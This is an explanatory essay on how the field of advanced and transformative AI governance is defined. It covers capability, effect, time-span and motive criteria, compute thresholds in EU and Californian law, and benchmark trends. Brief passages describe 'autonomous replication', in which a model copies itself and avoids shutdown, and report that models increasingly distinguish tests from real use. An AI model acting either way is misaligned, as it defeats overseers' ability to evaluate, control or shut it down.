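# Defining advanced AI governance: how it relates to transformative, long-term and longtermist AI governance

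## What AI governance is and how its names arose

AI governance is the body of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the study of how to make them good. A smaller field within it deals with highly capable AI, including systems that nobody has built yet. This field has no settled name. People working in it have called it AI strategy, long-term AI governance, longtermist AI governance, transformative AI governance and, more recently, advanced AI governance. The names overlap heavily, but they define the field by different criteria: how capable the systems are, how large their effects are, how far ahead those effects reach, or why people do the work.

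The word "governance" has a descriptive and a normative sense, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguished in his talk slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. In the descriptive sense, governance is the processes by which people make decisions and carry them out. In the normative sense, it is a good set of such processes, where "good" usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Dafoe keeps this distinction in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, and adds "safe" to the list.

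One example is the definition of a "high-risk" system in the European Union's AI Act, one of many definitions that the researcher Matthijs Maas collected in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023). An AI system is high-risk if, for instance, it is a safety component in a product that an outside body has to assess before it goes on the market. Software that runs a safety function in a lift could qualify. Someone describing AI governance in Europe would report that the category exists and what it obliges manufacturers to do, and could do so accurately even if they thought the scheme foolish. Normative questions include whether outside assessment prevents accidents and whether officials can revise the category quickly enough when the technology changes.

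In the handbook chapter, Dafoe counts behaviours, norms and institutions from every part of society as AI governance, not just those of governments, so it includes a company's internal policy on when to release a model. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda published at Oxford, Dafoe (2018) distinguishes governance from the neighbouring field of AI safety. Safety deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. For example, developing a method for detecting deception in a model is safety work, but a rule requiring companies to apply that method before release is governance.

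### Four terms the debate relies on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform, or learn to perform, about as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Beyond that, definitions differ. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists about twenty, ranging from satisfactory performance on many tasks to human-level performance on every task a person can do.

Dafoe defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at all important tasks". An AGI need not be superintelligent, but some writers expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI fairly quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

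An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. For example, a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove might count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

Longtermism is the moral view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key priority of our time, where "long-term" can mean millions of years or more. Longtermists usually care a great deal about existential risk, but someone who isn't a longtermist can also want to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today.

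### From "AI strategy" to "advanced AI governance"

Much of the field grew out of work on superintelligence, and its first vocabulary was that of strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Dafoe later recommended the book as a rich overview of the field's issues, highlighting chapters such as those on "decisive strategic advantage" and "the strategic picture". Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center opened in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, describes the centre's purpose as understanding and eventually shaping the strategic landscape of long-term AI development. As late as 2017, the host of a talk by Dafoe, then at Yale, introduced him as a scholar of "artificial intelligence grand strategy".

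"Governance" became the general label over the next year or so. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its origins to a Yale group on the global politics of AI (2016) and an Oxford programme on the governance of AI (2017). Dafoe founded the centre in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2021.

In 2017 Dafoe treated governance as one of four clusters within "AI strategy", alongside the technical landscape, politics and policy. In his agenda of August 2018, he made "AI governance" the name of the whole field and divided it into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance. He compared the three to parts of planning a city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel; research on politics is like studying the competing motives of developers, residents and businesses, and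 the harm they may do one another; and research on ideal governance is like drawing up master plans that everyone might agree on.

The agenda also contains the sentence that most later definitions are based on. Dafoe writes that the field of AI governance studies "how humanity can best navigate the transition to ...", with attention to politics, economics, military affairs, governance and ethics. The move from "strategy" to "governance" changed the field's name much more than its subject. Nearly the same sentence had defined "AI strategy research" in 2017, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* includes both versions.

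The agenda illustrates what a transition might involve with a scenario in which, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that an intensive effort lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. The laboratory does not know which abilities will come first, how they will combine or how hard it will be to build the systems safely. The "AI governance problem" is the problem of preparing for that situation and for all the other high-stakes implications of advanced AI.

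The phrase "advanced AI" was in the definition five years before Maas put it in the name. Dafoe explained in a note that the phrase "gestures towards" systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018, but does not imply the kind of generality that "AGI" does. The wording was deliberately loose, and what counts as "advanced" changes with the technology. When Dafoe reused the note in a 2020 essay, he updated the year to 2020.

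The 2020 essay also broadened the definition of AI governance to cover the transition to "a world with advanced AI systems". A second sentence, which *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* also quotes, related the field to how people make decisions about AI and to the institutions that would help them decide well. The definition thus combines the descriptive and normative senses. Dafoe wrote the essay mainly for longtermists, but held that readers who cared only about present-day policy could also see the field's value. He also asked longtermists to look beyond superintelligence, because quite ordinary AI could make surveillance cheaper, widen inequality or undermine nuclear stability.

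As the definition of "AI governance" broadened, the term no longer distinguished the people who had coined it from others in the field. Dafoe's handbook chapter begins with AI in transport, health, news and policing, and he describes attention to extreme and existential risks as the explicit priority of one part of the field. People in that part needed a qualifier, which is probably why new labels spread in 2021 and 2022. One of these labels, "long-term AI governance", covered any AI, near or distant, that could affect the long-term future. Another, "longtermist AI governance", meant work that people do for longtermist reasons.

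Writers never used these names consistently. In 2022 Maas, in *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance*, described a "Long-term AI Governance community" that aims to shape "advanced AI", whether understood as AGI or as transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects compare with those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This description combined three of the competing criteria in a single sentence. A year later Maas used "advanced AI governance" for largely the same people and problems, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* and in a companion literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, which calls it an emerging field.

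Maas's definition makes one substantive change, which is that the field should help the world "choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and then navigate the transition to that world. Dafoe's wording presupposes a transition, and the field's task is to find the best way through it. Adding "choose" puts the question of which systems to build at all clearly within the field.

The appendix to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* defines transformative and long-term AI governance with the same sentence, which shows how little the meanings of the older labels had diverged. The repetition may be a mistake, but if so it is an easy one to make, because AI that transforms society is very likely to affect its long-term future too. Maas does not ask researchers to settle on one label yet, but suggests that the community may eventually have to commit to some terms.

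### Systems, tools and the field

Disputes about these names often go wrong because the parties are defining different things. A definition of the systems specifies which AI is at issue. For example, a regulator might define "frontier AI" as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A definition of the tools covers the ways to govern those systems, from statutes and treaties to codes of conduct and a company's internal procedures. A definition of the field identifies which research and practice belong together. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* separates these three kinds of definition and adds "theories of change", which are accounts of how action now is supposed to bring about the desired outcome.

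They also have to meet different standards. When a definition of systems is written into law, someone's legal duties depend on it. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria Maas's review adopts as a starting point, requires such a definition to cover neither too much nor too little, and to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Small errors can have serious consequences. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s forbade states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them into orbit.

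The name of a field can be much vaguer than a legal definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that "environmental policy" is a meaningful category even though people still dispute exactly what "the environment" includes. The review makes this point about AGI, but the point applies equally to "advanced AI". Nobody could enforce a statute that applied to "systems substantially more capable than today's", but the phrase may be perfectly adequate for describing what a group of researchers studies.

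### Four ways of drawing the boundary

The 2018 agenda already contains, in some form, all four criteria used to define the field. Dafoe states the field's aim in terms of "advanced AI", which is defined by its capability, and then discusses "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects. He brings in time by warning of harms that will "spill across borders and generations". In the preface, he addresses readers who put extreme stakes first, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each of the later names defines the field by one of these criteria.

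Under the capability criterion, the field covers governance of AI that is highly capable and general, or much more capable than what exists at the time. It includes a requirement to test the strongest general-purpose models before release, but not a rule about spam filters.

The effect criterion concerns AI's effects on society rather than the system itself. If AI made most human labour economically redundant, its governance would meet the criterion whether the cause was one general system or thousands of narrow ones.

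Under the time-span criterion, AI counts if it could affect the long-term future. For example, surveillance software no more capable than today's would count if it could help a regime stay in power for centuries.

The motive criterion is about why people do the work. An official who drafts an auditing rule out of concern for people in the far future is doing longtermist AI governance, but one who drafts the same rule for other reasons is not.

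Where people draw the boundary of AI governance affects who gets counted as working in it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports a finding by Murdick and others that the definition of "AI research" affects which measures analysts use to compare countries, and hence which country looks ahead. Any measure of the governance field must likewise depend on how the field is defined. GovAI gives security threats from general-purpose AI as its central focus, but it also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy because it believes the solutions are intertwined. Counting people by employer would include a GovAI researcher who studies unemployment, while counting them by motive would require knowing why that researcher took up the subject.

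The field's scope is also tied to funding and hiring. Dafoe says the 2018 agenda focuses on extreme risks partly because it addresses scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize them, so the intended audience for the field's early outline included its likely funders. A fellowship that selects for longtermist conviction has far fewer candidates than one that selects for knowledge of export controls or machine learning, which can recruit from ministries and universities worldwide. The longtermist candidates may, however, agree more readily on what to work on.

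The choice of words may also affect whom policymakers listen to. Krafft and colleagues, cited in Maas's review, found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical function, while policymakers more often define it by its similarity to human performance. They suggest that the latter definition could lead policymakers to focus on future threats. If they are right, policymakers may be more willing to listen to a specialist in advanced systems than to a specialist in the software a welfare office already uses, even before either has presented any evidence.

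## Advanced AI governance: defining the field by how capable the systems are

The name "advanced AI governance" defines the field by how capable the systems it prepares for are, so the name is only as clear as the word "advanced". In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for such systems. The review treats definitions as better or worse for the purpose of building, studying or regulating AI, and does not look for a single correct one.

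### Three purposes and four families of definition

People who want to build advanced AI need a definition that identifies their goal and the relevant techniques. Outside researchers who study the technology and the companies that make it need one that picks out the systems with important consequences. Regulators need one that makes clear who has which duties. A definition that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another. For example, "a machine that really thinks" might inspire developers, but no inspector could check whether a company had built one.

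Maas also sorts the definitions into four families, according to what they describe.

The most familiar terms describe a system's form, meaning what kind of intelligence it is. These include AGI, superintelligence and "foundation model", a model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their main strength is their familiarity. Several leading laboratories say they are trying to build AGI, so the public can use the term to debate whether it wants them to, even if sceptics are right that they will fail. Their main weakness is that nobody agrees how to measure these forms of intelligence. If a law imposed duties on any company that "achieves AGI", people would first dispute whether any company had achieved it. Definitions by form can also leave out dangerous systems that are not general.

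Other definitions describe how advanced AI might be developed. Maas distinguishes eleven proposed routes, from simulating a human brain in software to training existing kinds of model with more computing power. Another is "seed AI", a program designed to understand and repeatedly improve itself. These definitions let a regulator target the technique that causes concern, but they depend on a guess about which technique will succeed. If advanced AI needed a new scientific insight rather than larger training runs, a small team without a large computing budget might develop it suddenly, and rules written for large training runs would not apply.

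Some definitions classify AI by its effects on society, not by how it is built. A "general-purpose technology" has effects as broad and deep as those of electricity or the internal combustion engine. "Transformative AI" is also defined by its impact. These terms let researchers draw on economic history without first deciding what kind of machine will produce the effects. But regulators may be able to recognise such a technology only after people have adopted it widely.

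The last family of definitions is based on critical capabilities, which are abilities that would make a system dangerous or mark a turning point for society. One is "autonomous replication", a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, although a focused human effort could still stop it. These definitions directly address regulators' concerns, and they apply whether or not a system is general. Maas considers this family the most promising for regulation. Its main weakness is that nobody can list all the dangerous capabilities in advance. If a law names five and a new model has a sixth, officials may not know how to classify it.

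Maas found the term "frontier AI" in two families of definitions. Some writers define a frontier model by how it was developed, using the amount of computation that went into training it. Others define it by comparison with the most capable models of the day, or by dangerous abilities such as designing chemical weapons. The choice of family matters because a model could meet one of these definitions and not the others.

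### What Maas's definition of the field includes

Maas's definition of the field also appears in the companion review, *Advanced AI governance*. It covers "the study and shaping" of governance, so the field includes both a scholar who explains why a treaty failed and an official who drafts the next one. The governance can be "local and global" and includes norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that can affect the research, development, deployment or use of AI. Both a condition attached to a research grant and a ban on using a finished product therefore count.

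The next phrase applies this governance to "existing and future AI systems" and, surprisingly, doesn't require those systems to be especially capable. Advanced AI appears only at the end, where Maas says the work should help the world choose what role such systems should play and then navigate the change that follows. The definition therefore limits the field's purpose to advanced AI, but not the systems its members may work on. A rule about today's hiring software could qualify if it helped society prepare for much more capable systems.

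Maas includes existing systems for a practical reason. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* quotes Dafoe's recommendation of "scalable governance", which means solving pressing problems in ways that will also be relevant to extreme ones later. For example, a scheme for reporting accidents with today's chatbots could give a regulator the trained staff and legal powers it would need in a more serious emergency.

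The companion review turns the definition into four tests, and research needs to pass only one of them. It can deal explicitly with future advanced systems. It can deal with today's AI, if at least some of its authors are interested in the implications for future systems. It can deal with today's AI for unrelated reasons, if people in advanced AI governance could learn from it. Finally, it can be unrelated to AI if it holds lessons for the field, as a history of how governments controlled an earlier technology might.

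These tests make the boundary very weak, because almost any good study of regulation *could* hold a lesson for advanced AI. Two of the tests also refer to "the advanced AI governance community", which assumes that we already know who is in it. Maas says that research does not need a particular moral or political motivation to count, but the second test depends on the authors' interests. That is a much weaker condition than requiring them to be longtermists, but it still requires knowing something about the authors as well as their work.

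Maas accepts this looseness and says the aim is not to police the field's borders. That is reasonable for a literature review, where leaving out a useful article does more harm than including a marginal one. A funder counting the people who work on advanced AI governance would need a much stricter definition.

The definition is also ambiguous about whether work must shape governance "in ways that help" the world choose and navigate, or only aim to. Maas presumably means that it must aim to help. If it had to succeed, nobody could tell who was in the field until the transition was over, and well-meant policies that backfired would be excluded.

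### Two definitions of "advanced AI"

Maas records two definitions of "advanced AI". The first covers systems "substantially more capable (and dangerous)" than existing ones, whether or not they are general. This definition is relative, because whether a system qualifies depends on what other systems exist. The second covers systems that are "highly capable and general purpose". It is absolute in form, since it refers to a fixed standard of capability, but the word "highly" does not specify that standard.

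A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A program that could only design viruses, but did so far better than any existing software, would be advanced by the relative definition but not by the absolute one, because it would not be general. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could well be considered highly capable and general, as the absolute definition requires, but it no longer meets the relative definition because newer models far outperform it.

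The relative definition comes from Dafoe's 2018 note, but a small change in wording has altered its meaning. Dafoe compared advanced AI with the systems of 2018. Today's leading models are far more capable than those systems, so advanced AI already exists under the original wording. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* omits the year and refers to "existing" systems, so the baseline depends on when the definition is read. Taken literally, this version means that no existing system can ever be advanced, because it would have to be substantially more capable than itself.

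Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models, give an idea of how fast this baseline moves. Nearly 1,000 specialists helped write its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many pairs of tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best score among leading models tested on the full set was 8%. Two models that could not process images took only the text questions, and the better of them scored 13.4%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

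A model that scored 50% in January 2025 would have been far ahead of every other system, making it a natural example of "advanced AI" in the relative sense. Less than two years later, the same model would be well behind the leading models.

The rise from 8% to 74.2% somewhat overstates how much the models themselves improved, because part of it comes from tools such as web search and code execution. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scores also depend on how testers handle refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

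The way the questions were chosen also helps to explain why the first scores were near zero. Phan and colleagues tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The exam therefore began as a set of questions that the models of the time could not answer, which makes it a relative measure, much like Dafoe's definition. This selection cannot explain how later models came to answer almost three-quarters of the questions.

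A high score does not show that a model is advanced in the absolute sense either. Phan and colleagues predicted that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, but warned that high accuracy alone would not show that a system could do research autonomously or was an AGI. The exam consists of closed questions with short, checkable answers, and running a laboratory requires much more than answering such questions.

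A moving baseline lets researchers keep preparing for systems beyond the current ones without renaming their field every two years, but it makes their past work hard to classify. A 2023 study of how to govern a model with the abilities of Claude Fable 5.2 was about advanced AI, but the same study started now would be about existing AI.

### The international report on "advanced AI"

At the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments asked a group of scientists to write a report on the safety of "advanced AI", so the scientists had to decide what the term meant. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the project, and 75 experts contributed to the interim version. The *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) kept "advanced AI" in its title but covered only general-purpose AI, which is AI that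 can perform a wide variety of tasks.

The report made this choice because general-purpose AI had progressed especially fast and its risks were less well understood than those of narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones. The writers also had little time. The report acknowledges that narrow AI can do damage too, for example through biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. It leaves autonomous weapons to other forums.

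The report sets a minimum level of capability because generality alone would have included many weak systems. It focuses on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the most advanced systems of the day, and names GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. This combines the two definitions that Maas recorded. A system has to be general, as in the absolute definition, and its capability is measured against existing systems, as in the relative one. However, it only has to match the best existing models, whereas Dafoe's definition requires it to be substantially better. The report can therefore discuss evidence from models already in use.

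Bengio notes that general-purpose AI is "a much weaker concept" than AGI. It even includes some systems that work within a single scientific domain, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. According to the latest edition, this is because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and where small molecules will bind to them. The border between general-purpose and narrow AI depends on how finely one divides up tasks.

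The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), no longer has "advanced AI" in its title, but it still describes its subject as the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. It remains restricted to general-purpose AI and is now also limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition was broader and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts.

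The second restriction selects risks rather than systems. A copyright dispute over the training of the world's most capable model involves advanced AI, but this restriction puts it outside the report's focus, while job losses and threats to human autonomy remain inside. The capability criterion alone could not separate these problems, since the same model may be involved in all of them.

The 2026 edition leaves the broader concerns to other assessments, especially that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The panel released its preliminary findings in July, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, including education, agriculture, human rights, child safety, and the science of AI and its trajectory. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, and warned at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly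 capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

### How the law turns capability into a number

A report can include a long explanation of "the most advanced AI", but a law needs a definition that lets a company determine whether it has a duty. Courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, so a judge might not understand "advanced AI" the way specialists do. The European Union and California have dealt with this problem by using a compute threshold, a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

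The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It classes such a model as having "systemic risk" if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

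This definition is relative and would be hard to apply on its own. Bengio and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged", because systems that excel at some difficult tasks still fail at some simpler ones. If one model is better at mathematics and another at biology, it may not be obvious which is more advanced. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can still argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them. The Commission can also change the threshold without fully revising the Act.

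The phrase "systemic risk" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society, such as mass unemployment. The AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which could include a model helping one group to make a biological weapon.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers of frontier models have to publish certain information about a new model when they release it. Those with annual revenues above $500 million also have to publish a framework explaining how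 they manage catastrophic risks. The revenue test is unrelated to capability, so smaller companies don't have to publish a framework even if their models are just as powerful.

A developer can estimate on which side of these lines a planned model will fall. The estimate needs only two quantities: the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. Roughly two of them go into making a prediction, and four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. This gives

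training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. In the EU, the provider would have to notify the Commission and, unless it could rebut the presumption, take on the extra duties. In California, the model would not count as a frontier model. If the developer used only 4 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. To reach the Californian threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

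The total also provides little information about a model. A model with half as many parameters and twice as many tokens would have the same total but might have different abilities. The formula leaves out data quality and what the developer trained the model to do.

Lawmakers still have a good reason to use training compute, even though it is a crude measure. One criterion Maas discusses for a legal definition is that people should be able to tell in advance whether a model will meet it, ideally before anyone develops the model. Training compute does well on this criterion because a company can calculate it before spending any money on training. By contrast, a company can test for dangerous capabilities only once it has a model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish between tests and real use, so testing before release could still miss dangerous capabilities.

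### When the number stops serving its purpose

Legislators use compute thresholds as a proxy for what a model can do, because computation is easier to measure. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a mismatch between such a proxy and the purpose of the law. The mismatch can arise because legislators misunderstood the technology from the start, as the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty arguably did with the words "in orbit", or because the technology changed after they chose a suitable proxy.

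American export controls in the 1990s are an example of the second kind. To keep powerful computers away from its adversaries, the government restricted exports of "high-performance computers", initially setting the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. But the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. If performance doubled at the same rate, ordinary computers would become about 32 times as fast in a decade, and a threshold set for exceptional machines would soon cover them too.

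The government had to update the threshold six times within ten years. Even so, the controls became less and less effective at stopping adversaries from getting the computing power they needed. The controls also restricted sales of ordinary machines. Maas adds that they may have harmed national security by holding back the American technology industry.

A technology is easier to define once it has settled down, but by then it may be widespread and much harder to control. Because of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, lawmakers who want to act early will probably have to accept a definition that they later need to correct.

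Compute thresholds for AI can drift in the same way. According to Bengio's 2024 report, the computation used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold each year, while algorithms were becoming 1.5 to 3 times as efficient each year. At that rate of growth in computation, a developer whose largest model used 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. If the efficiency gains continued, a level of performance that once required 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 after two to six years.

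These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold, and lawmakers have to choose a definition of "advanced AI" to know which change to make. If they choose the relative definition, to regulate the few most capable models of the day, the threshold has to rise, or it will gradually cover models that are no longer exceptional. If they choose the absolute definition, to regulate any model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall, because developers will be able to produce that ability with less and less computation.

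The first purpose also has a weakness, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after a better one appears. If a system that can help design a chemical weapon drops out of the regulated group because others have overtaken it, the law no longer covers that danger. Maas therefore suggests that fixed criteria based on dangerous capabilities may be more suitable for regulation than comparisons with the current frontier or thresholds based on compute.

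Since 2024 another change has weakened the link between training compute and capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, and from letting models use more computation while they answer. Larger training runs still help. Californian law counts computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it captures much of the work done after the initial training. But neither threshold includes the computation a model uses while answering a question, which is not training. Giving Claude Mythos Preview tools raised its exam score by eight percentage points with no additional training.

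Both laws have ways to adapt. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. In the EU, the Commission can designate an individual model that is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact. That power is probably the better safeguard against the newer kinds of improvement, because officials can consider what a model does in use as well as how much computation went into it. To use it well, they will need reliable tests of capability, which the compute threshold does not require.

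## Transformative AI governance: defining the field by the size of AI's effects

How much a model changes society depends on who uses it and for what, as well as on what it can do. Transformative AI governance is the governance of AI that could have very large effects, however capable or general the systems are. *Transformative AI*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for AI safety researchers, describes these as effects on human well-being, for example through the economy, state power and international security.

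Writers disagree about how large the effects have to be. Electricity would not meet the most demanding definitions, while models already in use probably meet the least demanding.

### A transition like the industrial revolution

According to the best-known definition, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out this definition to explain which AI the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had in mind when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Because a funder wants to know how many people a development would affect, and how deeply, Karnofsky started from the most significant developments in history and considered whether AI could compare with them.

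Karnofsky acknowledged that this leaves a lot to individual judgement and added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. AI qualifies if it can do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages. Finally, it qualifies if an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

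AI can meet the wages criterion without meeting the jobs criterion. Because pay is so unequal, AI that did only the best-paid work might do the work that earns half of all wages, while most of the world's workers still had jobs it could not do.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. If a system could do most jobs cheaply but every government banned it, it would meet the detailed definition, because the part about jobs concerns what AI can do. It would not meet the short one, because there would be no transition. Karnofsky had to reintroduce capability in the detailed definition to make the effect easier to recognise.

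Many readers took the short definition to mean something much smaller than intended. Muehlhauser's later clarification, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, attributes this to the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the original industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

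### Radical change, work and growth

Dafoe's 2018 agenda defines transformative AI more loosely, as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". The word "could" means that AI can qualify before it has changed anything. Because the definition includes power, it also covers AI that lets one state dominate others without making anyone richer. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that Dafoe did not specify how large a change has to be to count as radical. It also quotes a definition by Horowitz, under which transformative AI can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. That definition is based on capability rather than effects, so taken literally it would exclude a superintelligence that remade the whole economy.

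Other definitions replace the historical comparison with a number. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined the term as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. It is difficult to decide which work to count. If AI took on half of today's tasks and people moved into new occupations, it might then be doing much less than half of all work. Karnofsky's detailed definition avoids this problem by using a fixed list of jobs from 2016.

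Some forecasters use economic growth instead, and call AI transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times as fast. For an economy growing at a constant yearly rate g,

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g).

The economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. After a decade, it would be about a third larger at 3% and nearly 14 times as large at 30%.

Statistical offices already measure growth, so this definition is easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution. But it is extremely demanding. If AI made an economy 50% larger after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, hardly anyone would call the effect small, even though annual growth would have risen only from 3% to about 5%. Growth is also a poor measure of political or military change. A government might use AI to eliminate all opposition while the economy stagnated, and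 an AI catastrophe could make the economy shrink.

### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to reduce the confusion by distinguishing three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible change", meaning change that even a motivated group could not undo with the knowledge and resources it had. Electricity is an example, because trying to get rid of it now would disrupt healthcare and trade and probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

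"Narrowly transformative AI" could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons are the historical comparison, because they permanently altered conflict between great powers but did not reorganise most of the economy.

The term "transformative AI", used without a qualifier, means AI that could change most important aspects of life and society, as general-purpose technologies such as electricity have done. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that a widespread rise in productivity would be a key sign that AI had reached this level.

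"Radically transformative AI" could also cause changes extreme enough to show up sharply in long-run measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. There is no agreed single invention to compare it to. Steam power is a candidate, but historians disagree about whether it was decisive by itself, and both revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies. AI may be unusual because it is a set of methods that leads to a cluster of technologies, from language processing to robotics.

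The scheme is clear, but it gives "transformative" a second meaning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI transformative if its effects are like those of electricity, whereas Karnofsky's short definition corresponds to their radical level. A minister who hears that "transformative AI is likely within ten years" could reasonably prepare for either level of change.

The irreversibility requirement also excludes some serious harms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, arguing that humanity has made progress on such problems and can reverse them to a significant degree. This reason is questionable, since the harm to someone wrongly imprisoned because of a biased system may be irreversible. But it shows that their criterion concerns the direction of whole societies rather than the severity of harm to individuals.

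### Effects arrive late and depend on use

A regulator who waits for proof that AI is transformative may wait a very long time. Britain's industrial revolution lasted from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, and an observer in its first decades could not have seen the growth that followed. Karnofsky's clause about AI scientists depends on what people "ultimately" credit with causing a transition, which only later generations can know.

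There are two ways around this. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include the word "potential" in every level, because nobody can be certain in advance what effects a system will have. Muehlhauser instead distinguishes effects that have already happened from effects that AI has made more or less inevitable. When Open Philanthropy put the chance of developing transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, it allowed for some of the effects to appear later. Both approaches let people act earlier, but they replace an observable effect with a forecast, and experts can disagree about that forecast as much as they do about AGI.

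AI's effects also depend on diffusion, the process by which people adopt a technology. If two countries have the same model, but one allows hospitals, courts and factories to use it while the other confines it to research, the model might transform the first country and barely affect the second. The model's capabilities are the same in both countries, so someone studying its effects would also have to examine licensing, training, prices and public trust. Transformative AI governance is therefore broader than the regulation of developers.

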